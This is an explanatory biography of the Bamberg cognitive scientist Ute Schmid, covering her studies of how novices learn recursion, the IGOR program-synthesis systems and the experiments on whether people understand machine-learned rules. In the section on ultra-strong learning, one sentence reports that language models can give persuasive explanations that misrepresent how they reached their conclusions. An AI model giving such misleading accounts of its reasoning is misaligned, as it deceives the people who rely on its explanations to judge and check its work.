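# Ute Schmid: career and work of the Bamberg professor of cognitive systems

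## Training in psychology and computer science, and first posts, 1984 to 2004

Ute Schmid (born 1965) is a German computer scientist and psychologist who leads the chair of Cognitive Systems at the University of Bamberg. Her scientific reputation comes from her work on inductive programming and explainable AI, but many Germans know her instead for explaining artificial intelligence to teachers, schoolchildren and politicians.

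Inductive programming builds on two older ideas. The first is inductive learning, which means drawing a general concept or rule from individual cases. Children learn the word "dog" when adults point at dogs, rather than from a list of features such as fur, four legs and being a mammal, and they have to work out that barking matters but coat colour doesn't. Schmid used this example at the start of her doctoral thesis, *Erwerb rekursiver Programmiertechniken als Induktion von Konzepten und Regeln* (1994). The second idea is recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller and smaller cases until it reaches one it can solve directly. For example, the factorial of 5 is 5 times the factorial of 4, which is 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on down to the factorial of 0, which is defined as 1.

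Inductive programming, also called inductive program synthesis, is the automatic construction of computer programs from incomplete specifications, usually examples of input and output. Suppose a system is told that the list (1, 2, 3) should give 3 and the list (6, 4) should give 4. The second example rules out "the largest element", and a good system will produce a recursive program that finds the last element of any list. If the list has one element, the program returns it; otherwise it drops the first element and runs itself on the rest. Explainable AI covers methods that give people reasons for an AI system's output. A program that classifies a tissue sample as a tumour might also mark the cells on which the classification depends.

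### Two degrees and a doctorate

Schmid finished school in 1984 and studied psychology at the college of education in Landau, where she passed the intermediate examination in October 1986. She then moved to the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and received her Diplom, roughly equivalent to a master's degree, in March 1989. After that she began studying computer science at TU Berlin. The exact dates come from the Goethe-Institut's *乌特·施密特教授、博士简历*, a Chinese translation of her full curriculum vitae.

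She paid her way through the second degree with research jobs in psychology. In 1989 she worked on software evaluation in a project led by the psychologist Arnold Upmeyer and financed by the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research. From 1989 to 1994 she was a research assistant in general psychology under Klaus Eyferth, also at TU Berlin.

Schmid defended her doctoral thesis in the computer science department on 3 June 1994, but did not receive her Diplom in computer science until November. Presumably her psychology Diplom had been enough to admit her to the doctorate. Her two supervisors were the computer scientist Bernd Mahr and the psychologist Eyferth. Fritz Wysotzki, head of the university's group for methods of artificial intelligence, chaired the examining committee and became her next employer.

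### How people learn recursion

Schmid's doctoral thesis is about how people acquire a difficult skill, and nearly all the learners in it were psychology students. Automatic programming is a source of ideas for the thesis and, at the very end, a possible application. Short biographies sometimes describe both this thesis and her later Habilitation thesis as work on program synthesis, which is misleading for the doctoral thesis.

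Recursion suits such a study because beginners find it hard, yet experts' finished programs look much alike. In his foreword, Mahr remarked that many students never learn to formulate problems recursively. The psychologists Dirk Vorberg and Rainer Goebel had collected 383 example programs from seven textbooks and found that a small family of templates captured 120 of the 214 that worked on lists. An investigator can therefore say fairly exactly what a competent programmer knows, which is not true of most skills.

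Schmid proposed that this knowledge has two parts, which people acquire together. One part consists of schemas, which are templates with empty slots for the pieces of a recursive program: the test for the simplest case, the value to return in that case, the call on a smaller case, and the operation that combines the results. The schemas form a hierarchy from general to specific. The other part consists of rules for filling the slots, each attached to a particular schema. Given a new task, a programmer activates the most specific schema that fits and then applies its rules. Earlier researchers on induction had mostly studied how people learn to classify things, while those working on problem solving had mostly assumed that the classifying was already done. Schmid hypothesized that classification and problem solving develop by adjusting to each other.

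On this account, beginners build the hierarchy by analogy. They retrieve a solved example that resembles the task, compare the two (a step psychologists call mapping), and adapt the example's solution. They then form a new, more abstract schema from what the task and the example share. Much of this came from earlier models by the psychologist John Anderson and by Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Schmid's contribution was to combine schemas and rules in one structure, which she worked out for recursion.

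Schmid called the model's choice of representation a modelling proposal and said explicitly that it was not an empirically testable hypothesis. She could, however, test predictions about learning from examples. She did not implement the model as a computer program.

### Two experiments with novice programmers

A case study by Peter Pirolli and Anderson had shown why the choice of example might matter. One beginner wrote a first recursive program by adapting a similar one with great difficulty, then needed only half an hour for a second task with the same structure. A third task, which called for a different kind of recursion, took three and a half hours and many hints from the experimenter. But a case study cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the learner's background or motivation.

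Schmid therefore wrote her own learning environment, LEAR, around a very small programming language. It set the tasks, displayed the learning aids, tested each program on critical inputs and logged everything the learner typed. Students came for about three hours on each of four days. They spent the first two days on the language and wrote six recursive programs on the other two. Three of these used tail recursion, in which the answer to the smaller case is already the answer to the whole, as when finding the last element of a list. In the other three, the program still had to combine something with the answer to the smaller case, as when adding up the numbers from 5 to 0.

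The first experiment, which Schmid also published as a journal article (Schmid, 1994, *Programmieren lernen*), compared examples with explanations. Of the 49 psychology students who took part, only four had any programming experience, and theirs was rudimentary. The students were randomly assigned to three groups, in which 17 could call up explanatory texts, 16 example programs and 16 both. For the task of listing the numbers from n down to 1, for instance, the example was a program that produced a list of n sevens, and the explanation described what to do when n is 0 and what to do otherwise.

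Schmid expected examples and explanations to teach the same amount in the end, since a learner can work out from either what the other states openly, but she expected learning from examples to take more effort. The results roughly matched her expectations. The students with examples alone solved clearly fewer of the six tasks within the 30 minutes allowed for each. They also made more substantive errors. In a sample of 13 students per group, those with examples got the stopping condition wrong 60 times, compared with 30 times for those with explanations, even though they could have copied the correct condition from the example. The students with explanations made more mistakes with brackets. The three groups did not differ on the final test.

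Finding no difference is weak evidence that the groups learned equally well, because each had only about 16 people. The students also did poorly on the most important part of the test. They answered about 86 per cent of the questions on general knowledge about recursion correctly, but solved only 14 per cent of the items that asked them to write a new recursive program. The lack of a difference may therefore mean only that both groups learned little of the hard part. By chance, the examples group also had a worse average school mark in mathematics, 3.2 against 2.3 in the explanations group, where 1 is the best mark. This may explain some of its trouble with the tasks.

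Schmid worked with Barbara Kaup on the second experiment, which they reported separately in *Der Einfluß von Beispielähnlichkeit auf induktive Lernprozesse beim rekursiven Programmieren* (1994). This time all 55 students, again from psychology, received examples, which varied in five steps in how closely they resembled the task. If the task was to add up a number and all its predecessors, the closest example did the same thing but stopped earlier. The most distant one added up squares, and differed both in its stopping condition and in the value it returned there. For about half the students, bold type marked the parts that the example and the task had in common, so they didn't have to find them by comparing the two.

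One prediction was that students would learn most from examples moderately similar to the task at hand. A very similar example would help with that task but teach something too narrow to use elsewhere, while a very different one would teach nothing because the learner could not make the connection. To check this, Schmid and Kaup gave the students a final test and, at three points in the course, had them sort 28 small programs by similarity. The sorting was meant to reveal the schemas that the students had formed.

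Close examples and bold type both helped with the tasks, and students solved about four of the six on average. The predicted advantage for moderate similarity did not appear in the sorting, and the final test showed only a statistically insignificant tendency towards it. Schmid acknowledged that the effect might have been missed because each of the ten combinations of conditions had only five to seven students, and because the groups differed in their command of the language before the examples were introduced.

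Students who received the bold type did better at writing new programs in the final test, but those who had to find the correspondences for themselves were more likely, in the second round of sorting, to group programs by their type of recursion, as an expert would. Eight of them did so, compared with two of the students who had the bold type. By the third round the numbers were five and four, so the results only weakly suggest that making the comparison oneself builds better concepts.

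Schmid took some comfort from another finding, that the few students who used the type of recursion as a criterion in the second round scored higher on the final test than the rest. This fits the model, in which good schemas help people solve new problems. It would fit equally well if abler students did better at both, and the study's design cannot separate these explanations. On the whole, the thesis offers a careful model and good evidence that close examples and marked correspondences help beginners with the immediate task, but rather little evidence about what they learn from it.

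### Berlin, Pittsburgh and Osnabrück

The thesis ends by suggesting that a computer program might also use its scheme, storing schemas together with their rules and perhaps extending the hierarchy by solving problems. From 1994 to 2001, Schmid was a *wissenschaftliche Assistentin* in Wysotzki's group at TU Berlin. The title means "scientific assistant", but the post was for researchers who already had a doctorate and usually wanted a professorship. The University of Bamberg's *Prof. Dr. Ute Schmid* translates it as assistant professor.

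Her publications from these years reflect her shift from human learning to machine learning. The *Ute Schmid* page in the computer science bibliography dblp lists a 1997 article on programming by analogy and a 1998 paper with Wysotzki on the induction of recursive program schemes, a machine-learning version of the structures she had looked for in her students. She also continued to work in psychology. In 1996 she organised the First European Workshop on Cognitive Modeling, which grew into the International Conference on Cognitive Modeling, and in 1998 she published with Eyferth, Wysotzki and others on how people reason about space when they read a text.

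The Berlin post included two research stays at Carnegie Mellon, from October 1998 to March 1999 and from March to August 2000. The Goethe-Institut's dates rule out the order given in some biographies, which place Carnegie Mellon before the Berlin post. Carbonell invited her, and the DFG funded the stays. He was a natural host because his account of problem solving by analogy had been one of the two main models behind her doctoral thesis.

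In May 2001 she submitted a second major thesis for her Habilitation, the German post-doctoral qualification that traditionally opened the way to a professorship. The thesis was on program synthesis, specifically how a machine can derive functional programs from examples. Wysotzki, Mahr and P. Pepper reviewed it, with Carbonell as the reviewer from abroad. Schmid gave her Habilitation lecture at TU Berlin on 15 May 2002, and Springer published the thesis as a book in 2003.

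By then she had moved to Osnabrück University, where she was *akademische Rätin* from 2001 to 2004. The title, roughly equivalent to "lecturer", is for permanent or semi-permanent academic staff who rank below professor and usually teach a good deal. Schmid taught intelligent systems in the department of mathematics and computer science and also belonged to the university's Institute of Cognitive Science. She returned to analogy with her Osnabrück colleagues Helmar Gust and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger, this time studying how to compute it, and their joint papers appeared between 2004 and 2006.

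She also held several offices in the German Cognitive Science Society, whose members study the mind across psychology, computer science and neighbouring fields. She served on its board as secretary from October 2001 to August 2003, as second chair from September 2005 to March 2007, and then as chair until September 2008. From September 2010 to September 2012 she was responsible for its conference. All but the first of these terms came after she became a professor at Bamberg in September 2004.

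## Bamberg from 2004 and programs learned from examples

Schmid became professor of applied computer science at Bamberg, with responsibility for cognitive systems. The Goethe-Institut's version of her curriculum vitae gives the salary grade as C3, one below what was then the usual grade for a full chair. The University of Bamberg now lists the post as a full chair (*Lehrstuhl*) but gives no date for the change. She was vice-dean of the Faculty of Information Systems and Applied Computer Sciences from 2015 to 2017, and dean from October 2017 to September 2019. She has been executive director of the Bamberg Center of Artificial Intelligence since 2023, according to her entry in the university's research database, *Schmid, Ute*.

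Much of her research in the first decade there continued her Habilitation thesis on program synthesis.

### From plans to recursive programs

The thesis, *Inductive synthesis of functional programs* (2003), connects inductive programming with automatic planning. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It has to search again for every new problem, whereas a person who has solved a few small problems of the same kind often sees a general method and stops searching. Schmid wanted a machine to find the general method in the same way and write it as a recursive program.

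*Analytical Inductive Programming as a Cognitive Rule Acquisition Devise*, a later paper by Schmid, Hofmann and Kitzelmann (2008), gives the example of clearing block A, which is somewhere in a stack, by removing everything on top of it. The only permitted action is to put the top block of the stack on the table. A planner first solves the smallest cases. If nothing stands on A, it does nothing. If B stands on A, it puts B on the table. If C stands on B and B on A, it puts down C and then B. The "universal planning" in the book's subtitle means planning for every possible starting state of a small problem rather than for just one.

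The next step is to rewrite the plans as program terms. Let s be the starting state, and let put(B, s) be the state that results from putting B on the table. The three plans then become:

```
s
put(B, s)
put(B, put(C, s))
```

Each term has one more layer than the term above it. The machine looks for this regularity and uses it to construct a program. If A is on top, the program leaves the state unchanged. Otherwise, it puts the top block on the table and calls itself on the rest of the stack. The program works for stacks of any height without searching.

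Computer scientists call this last step folding because it reverses a simpler operation, unfolding. To unfold a recursive program, one replaces its call to itself with the program's full text, then does the same to the call inside that text, and so on. This produces a long expression without recursion in which the same pattern repeats. To fold such an expression, one looks for the recursive program that would unfold into it. The thesis also deals with abstracting general schemas from programs by analogy, which is close to what Schmid had earlier proposed for students learning recursion.

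The two-step approach came from Phillip Summers, whose 1977 system THESYS wrote programs in the language Lisp. THESYS first turned each example into a trace, an expression that computes the output from the input, and then searched the traces for regularities. In Schmid's version, a planner can supply the traces. The programs THESYS wrote could contain only one recursive function and could test only whether something was a single item or a compound list. They could therefore reverse a list but not sort one, since sorting depends on what the items are. Further progress was slow, and interest in the approach faded in the mid-1980s.

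Schmid developed the more general form of folding with Wysotzki in Berlin, and another colleague, Martin Mühlpfordt, programmed it. It can find several recursive functions at once, and a function may call itself more than once. The folding algorithm does not depend on what the symbols mean, so it can work on both block stacks and lists.

### The first IGOR system

Emanuel Kitzelmann wrote his master's thesis on this subject at TU Berlin in 2003 and continued the work at Bamberg. Schmid and Bernd Krieg-Brückner supervised his doctoral thesis, *Ein kombinierter analytischer und suchbasierter Ansatz zur induktiven Synthese funktionaler Programme* ("A combined analytical and search-based approach to the inductive synthesis of functional programs", 2010).

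Kitzelmann and Schmid's *Inductive Synthesis of Functional Programs* (2006) describes a system, which they later called IGOR1, that doesn't need a planner. It relies on there being only one way to take a list apart. Every non-empty list has a head, its first element, and a tail, the rest. If the input is [a, b, c] and the output is c, the output must be the head of the tail of the tail. IGOR1 works out such an expression for every example and compares the expressions. It copies the parts they share and inserts a test on the length of the input where they differ. It then folds the result into a recursive program.

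Kitzelmann and Schmid relied on a theorem in her book for the folding. Roughly, the theorem shows that the algorithm can solve the inner parts of a program separately. If an inner part has several valid solutions, the algorithm can pick any of them without affecting whether it can complete the outer part, so it need not go back and try the others.

They tested the system on ten list problems, and it wrote a correct program for each. Finding the last element of a list took 4 examples and 0.004 seconds, and reversing a list took 6 examples and about 0.45 seconds. The hardest program applied three different operations in rotation to the lists inside a list. It had five recursive functions, and IGOR1 produced it from 12 examples in about 7 seconds. When given one example too few, the system produced no program rather than a wrong one, which is useful in a tool for programmers.

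But these problems suited the method. IGOR1 still could not learn to sort, and users could not give it their own functions to build with. It also could not produce programs in which one recursive call contains another. Kitzelmann and Schmid said that it could not produce many interesting programs, including the sorting method quicksort.

### A worked example

IGOR2, which Kitzelmann presented in 2008, removed several of these restrictions by dropping the separate traces and working directly on the examples. It could also use background knowledge, meaning further functions that the user describes. Finding the last element of a list shows how it proceeds. The user supplies three examples:

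```
last([a]) = a
last([a, b]) = b
last([a, b, c]) = c
```

The letters stand for any elements. The notation x : xs means a list with first element x and remaining elements xs.

IGOR2 begins with a single rule that covers all the examples while staying as specific as it can. The three inputs are all non-empty lists, and the three outputs have nothing else in common, so the rule is:

```
last(x : xs) = y
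```

This isn't yet a program, because y appears on the right but not on the left, so the input doesn't determine its value. Such a variable is called unbound, and IGOR2 has to keep working on a rule as long as it contains one.

One thing it can try is to split the examples into cases. The rest of the list, xs, is empty in the first example and non-empty in the other two. The first example by itself gives the rule last([x]) = x, in which every variable on the right also appears on the left, so this case is finished. The other two examples generalise to:

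```
last(x : y : ys) = z
```

Here z is unbound. Splitting again would give one rule for lists of two and another for lists of three, and the program would fail on lists of four.

IGOR2 can instead replace the right-hand side with a call to a function it already has examples of, including last itself. To get b from [a, b], it could call last on [b], since the first example, with the letter changed, says that last([b]) is b. To get c from [a, b, c], it could call last on [b, c], since the second example covers that. It now needs some way of getting from the original input to the input of the new call, and it treats this as a small induction problem of its own:

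```
g([a, b]) = [b]
g([a, b, c]) = [b, c]
```

These two generalise to g(x : y : ys) = y : ys, with no unbound variable. The function g simply drops the first element. Putting it into the unfinished rule completes the program:

```
last([x]) = x
last(x : y : ys) = last(y : ys)
```

Given [7, 4, 9], the program calls itself on [4, 9] and then on [9], and returns 9.

In larger problems there are many ways to split the cases or choose a call, so IGOR2 has to search. It gives priority to programs with fewer cases and recursive calls. But the examples limit which steps make sense, so it examines far fewer candidates than a system that writes programs and then tests them.

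### Speed, and what it costs

Most rival systems wrote programs first and tested them afterwards. ADATE, by Roland Olsson, a computer scientist based in Norway, evolves programs by varying them and keeping the best. Olsson reported that ADATE took 570 seconds to find a program that reverses a list, over a thousand times as long as IGOR1 took. His computer was much slower, but that explains only part of the gap. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a pile of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver needed a few days to find a program for this puzzle, while IGOR2 needed 0.076 seconds.

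These figures don't come from a fair comparison, and Kitzelmann and Schmid said that adequate test problems were hard to find because each system had different restrictions. For the Tower of Hanoi, IGOR2 received the complete and correct lists of moves for one, two and three discs. On simple tasks such as finding the last element, IGOR1 also had no speed advantage over FOIL, a system that learns logical rules, since both finished in under a second.

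FOIL belongs to inductive logic programming (ILP), in which a machine learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. ILP systems can learn much the same programs by a different method. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) uses the same task of finding the last element and gives a solution whose two rules correspond to those above. It also shows how such a system could learn quicksort if the user supplies the operations of dividing a list around a chosen element and joining two lists. Much of the skill in ILP lies in choosing what to give the machine in advance.

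The IGOR systems also depend on how the user chooses the examples. The user must supply the smallest cases in order, so last([a, b, c]) is of little use without last([a, b]). Every example must also be correct. IGOR2 guarantees that its program reproduces all of them, so it will try to reproduce a typing error too. Kitzelmann and Schmid replied that a programmer who wants a particular function can easily write down a few correct cases. That is reasonable for a programming assistant, but needing complete, correct examples rules out learning from most real-world data, where errors and gaps are normal.

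The Bamberg group tried to extend the method to more problems. Crossley, Kitzelmann, Schmid and colleagues (2009) proposed using IGOR2 alone wherever it could solve a problem, and otherwise giving ADATE its partial solution as a starting point. Martin Hofmann, another of Schmid's doctoral students, worked with Kitzelmann on a version that recognises common patterns of list processing. Given examples of reversing lists with up to three elements, it selected the standard pattern for working through a list step by step and constructed the auxiliary function that the pattern required. Using these patterns made the system faster and widened the range of programs it could find, but the programs remained small.

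### A model of human rule learning

Schmid, who trained as a psychologist, also saw the method as a possible account of how people learn rules. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that children have a language acquisition device, which takes in the sentences they hear and produces a grammar. Schmid and colleagues suggested that people have a more general device of this kind, which they also use to solve problems and reason, and that IGOR2 might be a model of it. Like a child learning to speak, IGOR2 learns from positive examples only, without needing incorrect ones labelled as wrong.

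They gave IGOR2 problems from several areas of psychology. One was the Tower of Hanoi, because some people who solve it for a few discs work out the recursive method for any number: move all but the largest disc out of the way, move the largest, then move the others back on top of it. IGOR2 found the same method. In a language test, it received sentence patterns corresponding to "the dog chased the cat", "the girl thought the dog chased the cat" and one with a further layer, and it produced a rule for nesting such sentences to any depth. Learning what an ancestor is took longer, at 10.1 seconds, and used nine examples plus a few more examples for two auxiliary functions.

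Another task was to build a tower of blocks in a given order. An earlier program by John Koza had learned from 166 examples to put every block on the table first and then build the tower, which wastes moves. Schmid and colleagues said that even a young child would do better. The decision rules of Mario Martín and Hector Geffner solved 95.5 per cent of problems with five blocks and 72.2 per cent of those with twenty, using about two more moves than necessary. From nine examples, IGOR2 learned rules that always give the shortest solution.

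The result is impressive, but IGOR2 had a lot of help. It also received ten examples of two auxiliary functions, one of which recognises when a tower is finished. The blocks' names were in effect numbers giving their positions in the finished tower, so IGOR2 did not have to infer which block belongs on which. In the language test, it received word categories instead of words, along with a number for how deeply each sentence was nested. Schmid and colleagues defended the word categories on the ground that children learn these before complex grammar, but did not say where a child would get the number.

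They also acknowledged that a more general system would have to handle noisy data and that they had translated the planner's solutions into IGOR2's notation by hand. The strongest objection is the lack of psychological evidence. IGOR2 can reach the same rule as a person, but that doesn't show that the person reached it in a similar way, and the model doesn't predict here which mistakes people make or how long they take. Schmid and her co-authors conceded in 2015 that no empirical studies had yet compared in detail how people and inductive programming systems learn complex routines.

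### Workshops and a move into everyday software

In 2005 Schmid, Kitzelmann and Olsson organised a workshop in Bonn called Approaches and Applications of Inductive Programming. It brought together people who had been working on the same problem in separate communities. Wysotzki, Schmidhuber and Stephen Muggleton, the founder of ILP, gave invited talks. Kitzelmann and Schmid's main paper on IGOR1 appeared in 2006 in JMLR's *Special Topic on Approaches and Applications of Inductive Programming*, alongside work on logic and on learning control programs.

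Schmid has kept the series going ever since. Further workshops followed in Warsaw, Edinburgh and Odense, and from 2013 the main meeting took place every two years at Schloss Dagstuhl, a castle in Saarland that hosts invitation-only computer science seminars lasting several days. The University of Bamberg lists seven of these seminars, the latest being number 25491 in 2025, as well as meetings at a conference on learning and reasoning from 2021 to 2023. Her fellow organisers have come from universities and industry. For 2015, Dagstuhl's *Approaches and Applications of Inductive Programming* lists Muggleton, José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Benjamin Zorn of Microsoft Research. That seminar contributed to a 2016 journal article, co-written by Schmid, on computer models that solve intelligence-test problems.

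Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft organised the 2013 seminar with Schmid and Kitzelmann. He had developed the method behind Flash Fill, a feature of Excel 2013 and the field's first mass-market product. A user with a column of untidy names types the first one as it should look, and Flash Fill writes a small program that reformats the rest in the same way. *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World* (2015), which Gulwani wrote with Hernández-Orallo, Kitzelmann, Muggleton, Schmid and Zorn, presented this and similar tools to a wide readership of computer scientists.

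The overview explains why one or two examples can be enough, when most machine learning needs thousands. The user and the system share background knowledge, which rules out most of the programs that would otherwise fit. Flash Fill does this with a domain-specific language, a small programming language containing only the operations that one kind of task needs, such as cutting a word out of a text or changing capitals to lowercase. In a sense this was the opposite of the IGOR approach, which aimed at recursive programs in general. The field's commercial success came from narrowing the task. IGOR2 appears in the overview mainly as a model of human learning and as an example of using standard patterns of list processing.

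Gulwani and colleagues acknowledged that search was still too slow for complicated programs, so users would have to divide large tasks into smaller ones. They also noted that real data contained errors and that users needed a way to tell whether a program did what they wanted, which was harder if the system had invented auxiliary functions with meaningless names. Muggleton and Schmid took up this last problem in experiments they began around that time.

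Language models have since taken over most of what people wanted from automatic programming. They train on enormous amounts of existing code, usually start from a description in ordinary language, and write programs far larger than any that IGOR2 produced. They can often handle vague or slightly wrong requests. In 2015 Gulwani and colleagues saw a modest role for machine learning in ranking the programs that an inductive system had generated. Now the language model often generates the program, and the examples serve as tests that the program has to pass. IGOR2 needs no store of existing code, and its programs reproduce the given examples by construction, but these advantages matter mostly for small, exactly specified tasks.

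Schmid has continued this work since November 2019 as a research fellow at fortiss, the Bavarian state's research institute for software in Munich, where she specializes in inductive programming and code generation.

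## Testing whether people understand what machines learn, 2015 to 2026

Researchers in inductive logic programming often pointed out that their systems, unlike neural networks, learned rules that people could read. They had paid little attention to whether people understood those rules. Schmid and Muggleton, who organised the 2015 Dagstuhl seminar together, set out to test whether people did.

Muggleton, of Imperial College London, contributed the learning systems, above all Metagol, which builds rules by filling in templates (Cropper and Dumančić). In one template, A is related to B if A has some relation to C and C has some relation to B. Filling in "parent" for both of these relations gives "grandparent". If the available concepts don't fit the templates, Metagol can introduce a new concept with an arbitrary name such as p1. This is called predicate invention (a predicate is a named property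 or relation). Schmid contributed the methods of experimental psychology, which she had used since her doctoral thesis: control groups, random assignment and tasks that people can't solve from memory. Many of the participants were students at Osnabrück, where she had once taught.

### Michie's three grades

The experiments used a standard from Donald Michie, a machine learning pioneer who distinguished three grades of learner in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone. Most modern machine learning meets the weak criterion, and ILP meets the strong one by design. No one had tried to show that a system met the ultra-strong criterion, mainly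 because there was no agreed way to measure understanding.

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, a paper for the 2016 ILP conference, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues adapted a measure from primary-school reading tests. In these tests, children study a text and answer questions about it, some of which require them to infer things the text doesn't state. Schmid and colleagues replaced the text with a program. They defined its comprehensibility for a group of people as the group's average accuracy in applying it to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again.

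This measure tests for Michie's highest grade by comparing the scores of two groups. One group studies a set of examples, the other studies the program that a machine learned from the same examples, and both classify new cases. If the second group scores higher, the machine is an ultra-strong learner for that task and those people, whether or not they like the program or find it clear.

### Do invented concepts help?

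The 2016 study examined predicate invention. Without it, a program that defines "grandparent" in terms of fathers and mothers needs four rules, one for each combination of the two. With p as the label for "grandparent", the rule for a father's father is:

```
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and". With an invented predicate p1, which amounts to "parent", three rules are enough. The main one is:

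```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
```

Under the other two rules, X is a p1 of Y if X is Y's father or mother. For great-grandparents the reduction is larger, from eight rules to three. But the reader has to work out that p1 means "parent".

Schmid and colleagues first tried the material on 16 computer science students at Imperial College. It was too easy for them, with 13 answering every question correctly. About a third made notes on the question sheets, and some of these had, without being asked, given the anonymous predicates meaningful names before answering.

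The main experiment took place in Osnabrück in April 2016 with 78 cognitive science students, after nine others were excluded. All had taken at least one course in Prolog, the programming language used for these rules. They answered seven questions about each of four programs, which defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor". Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw only the labels q1 and q2. Each student received two programs with the invented predicate and two without. Some had to name the concept before answering the questions and others afterwards.

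Students generally scored higher with familiar words, although the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather". Students who recognised the concept also did better. On "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Students who are good at working through rules would also be good at recognising what they define, so this doesn't show that finding a name helps. Telling students to think of a name first made no general difference.

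The invented predicate did not help in general either. It seemed to help with "great-grandparent", but only for students who had meaningless labels and hadn't yet named the concept, and that result was not significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.09). Schmid and colleagues counted this as partial confirmation, which is generous. Scores were lowest for "ancestor", the only recursive program. Recursion may have been the difficulty, as it had been for the beginners in Schmid's doctoral research, but the students may also have been tired, because the questions on "ancestor" always came last.

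The test was also laxer than the definition. When the first question appeared, the program was still on the screen.

### A rule that students could use but not find

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported this study again and added a direct test of Michie's criterion. They disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry, because otherwise every student would have recognised the concept at once. The links between parents and children became links between invented substances, and "grandparent" became "exothermic".

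The participants were 43 Osnabrück undergraduates who knew Prolog and logic but not inductive logic programming. One group of 22 first saw only the examples and had to find the rule themselves. Thirteen tried to write one down, and one got it right. Muggleton and colleagues left that student out of the comparison. The remaining 21 in this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test questions. After they saw the rules that Metagol had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. A separate group of 21 saw the rules straight away and averaged 4.33. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 could be due to chance.

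The first group might have improved through practice, but the separate group had no practice on the chemistry problem and still scored far above 1.76. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from students being more willing to answer. Guessing at random on every question would give a score of about 3, so presumably many students without the rules ticked "don't know".

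People naturally do better once they are told the answer, but Michie's criterion requires this improvement, provided that the answer comes from a machine and people can use it. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy for them to apply. A more serious limitation is that the students could already read Prolog. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledged that further studies were needed and were already running one in ordinary language, with people who had no background in programming.

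Other researchers have accepted the result as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the same standard for AI systems that do research, because language models can give persuasive explanations that misrepresent how they reached their conclusions. In *Inductive Programming Lecture 6 Comprehensibility* (2024), Muggleton assigned the 2016 and 2018 papers as the reading for his students.

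### When an explanation does harm

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), which Schmid co-authored, examined whether a machine's explanations could lower people's scores as well as raise them. It defined the effect of an explanation as the average score of people who received it minus the average score of people who learned from examples alone, so a negative result means that the explanation did harm.

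They first tested noughts and crosses with Imperial College undergraduates, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They found no consistent effect. The adults already knew the game, and the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils.

The researchers therefore disguised the game, as they had disguised the family tree. In the Island Game, nine territories lie on three islands and carry symbols for resources. A player wins by holding all three territories of one island or three pieces of the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but the board looks completely different.

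MIPlain, a relative of Metagol, learned a strategy for positions that the player can win in one, two or three moves. The strategy uses pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories in a winning combination and the third is still empty. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one pair. To win in three, the player creates one pair, forces the opponent to block it, and can then make the two-pair move. The researchers turned these rules into short texts and pictures that also showed why the wrong move failed.

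Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on different ones, and then faced the first 15 again, rotated or reflected. During training, both groups learned which moves were right, but only one received explanations. The main analysis covered 58 of 90 Mechanical Turk workers, 29 in each group, selected for their middling initial scores.

The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. For two-move wins, the group that received them did better afterwards than the group that didn't (p = 0.028). For three-move wins, the group that received them did worse after studying them than before (p = 0.005). A parallel trial with Bamberg students found no significant effects, but it compared a group of seven with a group of two.

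Ai and colleagues explained this pattern by a "cognitive window", which has two conditions. The first concerns how much a person can learn. If people can take in at most n rules, the number of programs they can search through is roughly

```
mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ
```

where m is the number of templates, p the number of predicates and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, m was 4 and p and j were both 2. Judging by the strategies they wrote down, the Mechanical Turk workers could manage two rules and the students four, which gives about a thousand programs for the workers and a million for the students. The three-move strategy has seven rules, for which the same formula gives about 34 billion. People who study such an explanation pick up only part of it and then play worse than if they had worked things out for themselves.

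The second condition is that applying the explanation must take less effort than solving the problem directly. Ai and colleagues estimated the effort of applying it by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. An explanation of one-move wins doesn't meet this condition, because the player only has to spot the empty territory. The two-move strategy meets both conditions because it is short enough to learn and saves effort.

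The account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it independently, because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules from what the same participants wrote after playing. A proper test would measure the limit first and then predict which explanations will do harm. The researchers called their results preliminary because they came from a narrow domain and groups of very different sizes. They suggested teaching complicated strategies in small pieces.

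Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) followed up this suggestion in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. They taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight on a balance scale using merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted rows into longer ones. People who learned to merge first did better than those who learned to sort first, and some rediscovered the principle of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Explanations based on the machine's rules helped people adapt their strategies. Since these participants didn't know Prolog, the study partly answers the main objection to the 2018 result.

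### Explanations by language models

In the Island Game and sorting studies, people had turned the machine's rules into readable explanations using templates written by hand for each task. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer, Schmid and Muggleton (2025) tried using language models to do this instead. According to the paper's subtitle, explanations by language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching the strategy in question.

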